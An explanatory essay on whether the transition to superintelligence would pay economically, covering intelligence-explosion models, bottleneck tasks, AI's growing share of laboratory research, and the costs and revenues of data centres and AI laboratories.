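# Would the transition to superintelligence make economic sense for humans?

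## What would it mean for the transition to pay, and for whom?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No system on the market meets that description yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and they and their investors now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Definitions vary. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the word for systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI, according to *Less work, equal pay*, The Decoder's article on the company's economic policy proposals.

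Transformative AI is AI that can do every economically essential task without human help, so that production no longer requires human work. It need not coincide with superintelligence. A brilliant program without good robots to direct would still leave plumbing and nursing to people, while competent machines that could do every job would transform the economy even if none of them surpassed the best physicist. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, uses a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that machines replace workers closely enough for growth to be driven by adding machines alone.

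The classic argument for expecting very fast progress comes from the mathematician I. J. Good (1966). He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every human at all such work could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

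An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, so that progress accelerates. Good thought it would "unquestionably" happen. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats it as a question of how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose that making an AI 10 percent better lets it find another 5 percent, which lets it find another 2.5 percent. The gains keep shrinking and add up to about 20 percent. If 10 percent instead leads to 11, and 11 to 12.1, the gains keep growing. In the case that Yudkowsky calls a fizzle, humans stay cheaper than machines for most skilled work and advanced AIs are not worth the cost of building, so whoever paid for them would get little in return.

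Explosive growth means that the growth rate of the whole economy keeps rising. At a steady 2 percent a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years; under explosive growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. AI could improve very quickly without causing explosive growth, for instance if building power stations and getting building permits still took as long as they do now. According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth depends on whether a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

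### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI already does part of the work of making better AI, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown.

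A second report with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, has more detail. The company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, a caveat Infobae repeated in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, credited all its central ideas to people. For its November successor, some of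 them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

Outside assessments of AI progress differ. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an employee of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, relays the objections that Anthropic had withheld much of the data from the public version and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster. Spending affects whether the transition pays, because if doubling the speed of progress takes four times the money, each improvement costs twice as much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the best-known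 forecasts imply.

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, nevertheless signed a call for immediate work on the economics of transformative AI. Davidson and his co-authors were among the first to sign.

### Who pays

Four groups bear the burdens of the transition. Investors put up the money for chips, data centres and salaries. Customers and taxpayers pay through prices, electricity bills and public subsidies. Workers lose income where machines take over their tasks. The fourth group is everyone exposed to the risks, including people who have never owned shares or used a chatbot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists many dangers they could face, from new biological weapons to a seizure of power by AI systems or the people who control them. It also predicts much longer healthy lives and great material abundance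 if things go well. Most people belong to several of these groups. A nurse, for example, may own a small stake in a chip maker through her pension fund, use a chatbot at home and worry about her job.

An example with invented figures shows how one project can enrich one group at another's expense. A company spends $170 million over ten years to build and run an AI bookkeeping service for one region's small firms. The firms pay it $200 million over that time, instead of the $300 million they would have paid human bookkeepers. The bookkeepers find lower-paid work and earn $210 million. The data centre needs new power lines, and the electricity company spreads their $15 million cost over household bills. There is also a 1 percent chance that the service fails so badly that the region loses $2 billion without compensation, which amounts to an average loss of $20 million.

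| Who | What changes | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Revenue of $200 million, costs of $170 million | +$30 million |
| Customers | Pay $200 million instead of $300 million | +$100 million |
| Households with electricity bills | Pay for the power lines | −$15 million |
| Bookkeepers | Earn $210 million instead of $300 million | −$90 million |
| Everyone in the region | 1 percent chance of losing $2 billion | −$20 million |
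| Sum | | +$5 million |

The investors will go ahead because they stand to gain $30 million. The region as a whole comes out slightly ahead, but the bookkeepers don't benefit unless someone compensates them. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent instead of 1, the region loses $15 million on the project, while the investors still gain $30 million.

Economists call the power lines and the danger externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one who makes it, like the noise from a neighbour's party. Governments can shift such costs back to the people who cause them. OpenAI itself has proposed that data centres "pay their own way on energy" and that public-private deals for new power lines protect taxpayers from commercial losses.

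The customers' $100 million adds to their consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay. Someone who would pay $60 a month for an AI assistant and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $40, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Surveys give a hint of how large this surplus can be. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. In a separate question about giving up some of their team's staff, the median was 40 percent.

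Some of the investors' profit may be rent, which economists define as income above what it takes to keep a resource or a firm in its present use. It usually comes from scarcity or market power. For example, the owner of a flat beside a new railway station collects more each month without improving it. If the bookkeeping company's investors would have accepted a profit of $10 million, the other $20 million is rent. A competitor could force the price down until that $20 million went to the customers instead, but this would not make the region any richer.

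### Work and ownership

If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, perhaps $60 goes to its workers and $40 to whoever owns the ovens and the building. For a whole country, these portions are called the labour share and the capital share of income. The American labour share is about 60 percent, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute.

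Ovens and bakers are complements because each is worth more when there is more of the other. A lone baker has little use for a fifth oven, but five bakers can each earn more with five ovens than with one shared oven. A machine that kneads, shapes and bakes unattended is a substitute for bakers, because it can replace them. Trammell and Korinek describe labour and capital in today's economy as complements on the whole. The number of machines grows much faster than the number of workers, so labour is scarce relative to capital. *The Economics of Transformative AI* credits that scarcity with the large rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution. Before then, land was scarce and valuable, and human labour was worth comparatively little.

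A bottleneck task is one that production requires and that improves slowly, so it can limit total output. If the automatic bakery still needs a human driver for every delivery, driving is a bottleneck task, and the number of drivers limits how much bread the bakery can sell, however many ovens it buys.

If machines became good substitutes for people in all kinds of work, labour's share of income would fall towards zero, but wages could rise or fall. A smaller share of a larger income can be worth more; for example, 10 percent of 1,000 is more than 60 percent of 100. Korinek and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which the American labour share drops to 45 percent by 2030 while output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Suppose output without AI would have been 100, with 60 going to labour and 40 to capital. With AI, labour would receive 45 percent of 132, or about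 59, and capital would receive about 73. Workers as a group would receive about as much as they would have without AI, and the owners of capital would receive practically the whole gain.

### Output, profit, consumption and well-being

People who argue about whether AI will "pay" may have different quantities in mind. Total output is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Company profit is what a firm keeps after its costs. Human consumption is what people eat, wear, live in and enjoy. Well-being is how good their lives are, including whether they survive.

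Output can grow much faster than consumption. An economy might produce 100, of which people consume 80 and invest 20 in new buildings and machines. Ten years later it might produce 200 but put 110 of that into data centres, power stations and robots, leaving 90 for people to consume. Output would have doubled, but consumption would have risen by only an eighth. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* takes the idea further, describing a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines, each time for good business reasons.

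GDP can also miss gains. It largely excludes what people do with AI at home, such as getting help with a tax form or a child's homework. Korinek and colleagues leave both the value of that use and catastrophic risk out of their model, so their 32 percent figure covers only output.

The spending on AI comes early and many of the hoped-for benefits come late, so comparing them depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down future money or well-being against the present. At 5 percent, $100 due in thirty years is worth about $23 today; at 1 percent, it is worth about $74. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about whether the transition is worthwhile. Few people object to discounting money, because money invested now can grow. Discounting well-being is more contentious, because it counts a child's health in 2056 for less than a child's health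 today.

An extra dollar also adds less to a person's well-being the richer they already are, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. They use "curvature" to measure how quickly the benefit shrinks. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount, so going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 does as much for a person as going from $40,000 to $80,000. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and no raise above $40,000, however large, adds more than going from $20,000 to $40,000 did. A person with the higher curvature therefore has much less reason to accept a risk of death in exchange for ten times their income, and even less if they are already well off.

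## When would spending on AI return more than it costs to the economy as a whole?

Whether AI repays what an economy puts into it depends largely on how much each improvement helps to bring about the next. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a single equation to examine Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines could design machines:

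dA/dt = g · A^(1+φ)

Here A is the capability of the machines and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. If A starts at 1, g is the initial growth rate. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate at any moment, g · A^φ, so φ (phi) determines how that rate changes as A rises.

Suppose g is 5 percent a year. If φ is zero, capability keeps growing at 5 percent a year forever. Each time capability quadruples, the growth rate halves if φ is −0.5 and doubles if φ is 0.5.

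| Years from the start | Capability if φ = −0.5 | Capability if φ = 0 | Capability if φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The 40 years come from solving the equation, which gives A = 1/(1 − gφt)^(1/φ), where t is the number of years. The denominator reaches zero, making capability infinite, when t = 1/(gφ), and 1/(0.05 × 0.5) is 40. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so the result means only that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of electricity, stopped it. Most of the acceleration comes very late. After 20 years, capability would be 4, compared with 2.7 under steady growth, and an observer could easily attribute the difference to a few good years.

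According to Davidson and colleagues, φ combines opposing effects. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers φ, but more capable machines do better research on their own successors, which raises it. The equation doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Yudkowsky calls the gain from each round of improvement "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor, the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of short-lived fragments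 of split atoms. If none had arrived late, the same average would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

A multiplication figure that stays at 1.0006 gives a constant doubling time, so Fermi's reactor corresponds to φ = 0. For φ to be positive, the figure would have to rise as the neutrons multiplied, or the time between generations would have to shrink. That time matters for AI too, since Yudkowsky points out that an AI that improves by rewriting its own software can reinvest the gain immediately, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

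Yudkowsky gives arguments on both sides. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If intelligence works the same way, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might achieve little more than one. But evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is heavily simplified. It also concerns generations of natural selection rather than dollars of investment.

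### The loops through output, chips and software

AI needs chips and electricity as well as ideas, and somebody has to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single equation with a model of the whole economy.

In an economy without AI, people save part of what they produce and use it to buy machines, which raise output. That loop is too weak to make growth accelerate, because each extra machine adds less than the one before if the number of workers stays the same. Once AI can do some of the workers' tasks, savings can buy labour too. Higher output pays for more chips, the chips run more AI workers, and these produce more output. Some AI workers design better chips, so the next dollar buys more computing power. Others improve the software, so each chip can do the work of more people.

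The hardware and software loops build on trends that are already rapid. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. At that pace, a training run that needs 90,000 chips this year would need 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after.

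Feedback loops in technology are not new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long powered the tools for designing better chips. Whether AI returns more than a dollar of output for each dollar spent on running it depends on how strong the feedback loops are together.

A made-up economy can illustrate both sides of that line. It has a stock of machines and AI worth 100, produces 100 a year and reinvests 20, so its stock grows by 20 percent a year. If doubling the stock raises output to 214, reinvesting a fifth of that adds about 43 to a stock of 200, and the stock's growth rate rises to 21.4 percent. After ten doublings, it reaches 40 percent. If doubling the stock raises output only to 187, the growth rate falls to 18.7 percent, and after ten doublings it is 10 percent. In the first equation, φ is 0.1 when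 growth speeds up this way and −0.1 when it slows down.

In the model, which side of the line an economy is on depends on three things: the labour share today, how quickly returns to research diminish in chips and in algorithms, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. Using estimates from earlier studies, the model predicts explosive growth once AI performs 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 percent, the long-run growth rate only doubles.

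The steep climb between 8 and 13 percent is typical of feedback. If each extra dollar of output leads to another 50 cents, which leads to another 25, and so on, the later rounds add up to $1. At 80 cents per dollar they add up to $4, at 95 cents to $19, and at a full dollar they grow without limit. So a small increase in automation raises output far more near the threshold than at the start.

In their summary of the work, Davidson and his co-authors estimate that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to cause explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Chip research has consistently yielded much larger gains than research elsewhere. In one of their simulations, AI automates all software research and only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output grows toward infinity within six years.

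We probably haven't passed the 13 percent threshold yet in the sense the model requires. A program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check has taken over only part of the task, and the threshold applies to building sites and hospital wards as much as to law firms. Even past the threshold, growth could take many decades to become dramatic if the loops were only just strong enough.

The threshold is low most of all because the model assumes that more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another, including the tasks left to people. If AI did a hundred times as much of the tasks that account for half the economy's costs, and people did the same amount of the rest as before, output would rise tenfold. If AI did a million times as much, output would rise a thousandfold. Output in the model has no ceiling, so no task is a real bottleneck.

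### What bottleneck tasks do to growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume the opposite in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, every task is essential, and output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. In the example above, output would rise by only 35 percent even if AI did an infinite amount of its half.

The height of the ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task compensates for less of another. At 0, more of one task doesn't compensate at all, and at 1 the ceiling disappears. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main calculations. The table applies their formula to three cases in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changes.

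| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Output if elasticity is 0.3 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of the economy) | 1.01 times today's | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work (a third of the economy) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95 percent of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The paper roughly estimates that people could do half of all paid work remotely at a computer. At its preferred elasticity, perfecting all of that work would make the country only about a fifth richer, which is surprisingly small. But the bottom row shows that the gain depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has been able to measure for an economy full of capable machines.

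The low figure fits the past fairly well. A firm automates a task when machines become as cheap as people, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve at their tasks faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American industries that Jones and Tonetti examined. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones, the private sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth (the output growth that additional workers and machines don't explain) up to 2023. The loss would have been this large because further improvements at the same few tasks would soon have added little.

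Jones and Tonetti then run two versions of the model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In the first, machines keep improving at the pace of the American private sector since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. By comparison, output in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is 32 percent higher by 2030. In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

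In the second version, the feedback corresponds to a φ of 1.06 and growth begins at 4.2 percent. With those numbers, the equation from the start of the section reaches infinity after about 23 years. The full simulation, which starts in 2020, takes about 40 years because bottleneck tasks delay the explosion even when they don't prevent it.

In the first version φ is −0.05, so close to zero that a small error in the data could change whether growth eventually explodes in the model. This would hardly matter to people alive today. When Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines end up doing all tasks or leave 3 percent to people forever, the income paths in this version were indistinguishable for the next 75 years. National growth figures would therefore be a poor guide to which path a country was on.

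The historical measurements are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks that firms had automated and estimate when each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation in the private sector was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the yearly advantage of machines over people there falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important. As AI workers multiply, each additional one contributes less, because the tasks that only people can do become relatively scarcer. But they argue that AI can offset this by taking over new tasks fast enough. A hundredth oven is useless in the bakery that needs a human driver for every delivery, but once vans can drive themselves, the bakery can use all its idle ovens. Jones and Tonetti's own model also produces an explosion when machines eventually learn every task.

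The two camps are closer than their headline numbers suggest, and they differ mainly on how soon the last tasks will be automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces much of the disagreement between AI executives and economists to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti expect that people will still be sitting up with confused dementia patients and rewiring old houses for several decades. But their historical rates come from machines that each did one narrow job, and a single AI that could learn most jobs would break that pattern. Whether it could also do physical work in unfamiliar homes depends on robots.

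### Bottlenecks inside AI research

Research on AI itself could be the exception, since most of it happens on computers, but it has bottlenecks too. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices (a routine step in many calculations) very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of such bottlenecks.

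Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily remove them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it gets done per unit of computing power. Simple models treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, running ten times as many copies of a mediocre research system is a poor substitute for one that produces better ideas.

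Adding researchers also speeds up progress less when there are already many of them. In the usual models, doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because many research steps, such as analysing an experiment, have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The article still considers a technological explosion probable once AI does the research, but argues that past data support this less strongly than proponents usually claim.

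### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Even if AI helps improve AI, this feedback may be too weak to sustain progress by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. The clearest evidence would be faster progress on a constant budget, but nobody has been able to observe this directly because the leading companies' budgets are rising steeply.

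Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Around 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

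Anthropic derived these shares from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* relays the company's warnings that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The share of work Claude does also differs from the resulting gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people needed as long as ever for the remaining 74, research would go about 35 percent faster. Even at 90 percent, it would go only ten times as fast, because people would still need as long as ever for the remaining tenth.

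Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up is consistent with a gain that modest. In August it judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR later found that the pace of model improvement had doubled, but that pace also depends on computing power.

Claude is also getting better at the choices that Jones assigns to people. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement about what to do next 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. If this continues, one of the main constraints on AI research will become much weaker.

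The October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, seems to conflict with Google's claim of self-improving AI. It found no significant overall acceleration of DeepMind's AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the production code, but people still had to correct about 88 percent of changes. DeepMind's index of Gemini's progress on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference could be due to chance. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

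Around the same time, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In late November DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further and said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' abilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He didn't quantify the effect (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026). He also credited investments and technical bets from six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change (Xataka, *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*).

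The October report deserves more weight for now because it gives measurements, which the interview does not. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking a month after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day over its plan to spend $205 billion this year, as Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo* describes. Both accounts could still be true. AI may have sped up DeepMind's research too little for its index to distinguish the effect from luck, or the effect may have grown since the October report.

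The software loop exists and is getting stronger, but the published figures don't show that it could sustain itself without rising budgets. One way to judge its strength is to ask whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the amount of research that AI can do on a given set of chips. If it does, a fully automated laboratory would keep accelerating. The effect is hard to estimate in today's laboratories because the staff, the chips and the AI all change at once.

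Even a strong software loop would be only the first step towards explosive economic growth. Better AI has to raise the output of farms, factories and hospitals before the extra output can pay for more chips, and bottleneck tasks limit the gains there too.

### Output for whom?

All these economic models measure the return on AI as output anywhere in the economy. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on training and running an AI model. Drug makers use it to find medicines and builders use it to plan sites, and a year later they have together produced an extra $150 billion of output. The economy has got back more than it spent. But if competition keeps the AI model cheap and the company collects only $60 billion from these users, the people who financed it have lost $40 billion.

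This loss doesn't affect investment in the growth models. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy invests a fixed 20 percent of its output every year, whatever return investors get. Real investors can stop if their returns are too low. If the gains go mainly to customers, and the customers spend them on holidays instead of data centres, the gains won't finance the next round of chips, even though the last round was worth its cost to the economy.

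## Would the investors who finance it earn their money back?

Investors' money passes through three kinds of company. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell processors and get paid on delivery. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft put the processors into data centres and rent out the computing power. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of that power to train models, then sell access to them. A chip maker can profit from a data centre that never earns back what its builder spent, so some investors could earn their money back even if others don't.

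### What the data centres have to earn

This spring, analysts expected the four biggest builders of data centres to invest about $665 billion in 2026, according to *Three theses on AI value capture*, by the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo. By November the companies' own plans came to about $730 billion: $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $140 billion for Meta, according to a German stock analysis, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

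Suppose equipment costing $100 lasts five years and its owners want a return of 10 percent a year. It must earn $26.38 a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. In the first year, $10 of that is the owners' return and $16.38 repays part of the price. In the second year, the owners have $83.62 left to recover, so their return is $8.36 and the repayment is $18.02. After the fifth payment, they have recovered the full $100. On these terms, $665 billion of equipment must earn about $175 billion a year, and $730 billion must earn about $193 billion.

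| How long $730 billion of equipment lasts | Needed each year for a 5% return | For a 10% return | For a 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $268 billion | $294 billion | $320 billion |
| 5 years | $169 billion | $193 billion | $218 billion |
| 8 years | $113 billion | $137 billion | $163 billion |

The equipment's lifetime makes more difference than the return. If the equipment lasts three years instead of five, it has to earn about $100 billion more a year. A processor can become worthless long before it breaks, because a newer one does the same work with less electricity. So far, the shortage of computing power has kept old processors valuable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that rental prices were rising this spring even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which date from 2022. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so the figure for a whole data centre falls between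 the rows of the table.

Some of the money isn't for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that "most" of the $220 billion will go to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*, but that could mean 55 percent or 95 percent. If a quarter of the four companies' spending served other purposes, the AI part would have to earn about $144 billion a year instead of $193 billion.

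But these sums cover only one year's purchases. If the companies do invest $1,163 billion in 2027, that equipment will need another $307 billion a year, bringing the total for both years' purchases to about $500 billion a year.

In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion, 39 percent more than a year earlier, and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, 48 percent more. At an annual rate, their combined revenue rose by about $95 billion. To recover the $390 billion that the two companies are investing this year, they need about $103 billion a year after running costs. The added revenue falls short of that even before running costs are subtracted, although much of this year's equipment isn't running yet. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years.

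The companies building the data centres are running short of cash. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over twelve months, and in the third quarter Meta's investments exceeded the cash from its operations for the first time. Five of the large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. A company has to pay its bondholders on time even if its data centres aren't full, while shareholders can wait for profits. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that the credit rating agency Moody's warned in July that large technology companies were moving from software businesses to ones that need enormous amounts of equipment.

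### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 percent from the second, and its operating loss was $567 million. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) takes these figures from the amended filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public in November. OpenAI's revenue also grew by about half, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*). Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* warns against comparing the two companies' revenue directly, because they have historically calculated it differently.

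Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but most of it involved no spending. The company had raised money with notes that lenders could later exchange for shares. If a $100 note entitles its holder to shares that have risen to $300, accountants record a $200 loss, even though the company is doing better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers the company profitable for most practical purposes, and points out that by the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion of it.

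The payments Anthropic has promised are a bigger worry. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of this within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Nearly $450 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). That averages about $106 billion a year.

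In the third quarter Anthropic spent about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. To cover $106 billion a year in computing costs at that ratio, it would need revenue of about $180 billion a year, just over two and a half times its present pace. If it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would get there in under a year. But growth had slowed to that rate from more than 140 percent the quarter before, and The Business Times' *Surging revenue, widening losses and a sweeping AI vision* reports Anthropic's warning that many of its largest clients have no long-term contracts and could stop spending. If they do, Anthropic can't cancel most of its data-centre contracts.

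Buyers of Anthropic's shares have to hope for much more than that. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day. If its profits never grew, a 10 percent return on that price would require annual profits of $175 billion, more than twice its current annual sales. The price therefore makes sense only if investors expect years of very rapid growth.

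The companies also finance one another, so their risks are connected. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and four other suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic spends much of its money on their chips and data centres. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and suppliers would lose revenue their customers had promised, all at once.

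### Creating value and keeping it

Innovators can end up with only a small share of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured around 7 percent at first, then lost about a fifth of that advantage each year to imitation. These figures count only profits above a normal return on the money invested, so investors can do reasonably well in an industry that keeps 2 percent. But a technology's importance alone doesn't mean they will make a fortune.

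Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect AI laboratories to keep little of the value they create. A company that uses an AI model through a software connection can switch to another by changing a setting, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. The company also keeps its data and any models it has adapted. The laboratories must therefore keep competing for the same customers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading laboratories can charge. When the essay appeared, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. A customer might pay 20 times as much for better legal advice, but not to sort emails that the cheaper model sorts just as well. If the leading laboratories all raised their prices, many customers would switch to cheaper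 models.

Prices have collapsed. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that processing the same amount of text at the same quality cost $17 at the end of 2024 and costs 50 cents today. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80 percent. Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower profits, though, because costs have fallen too. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 81 percent less on computing per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025.

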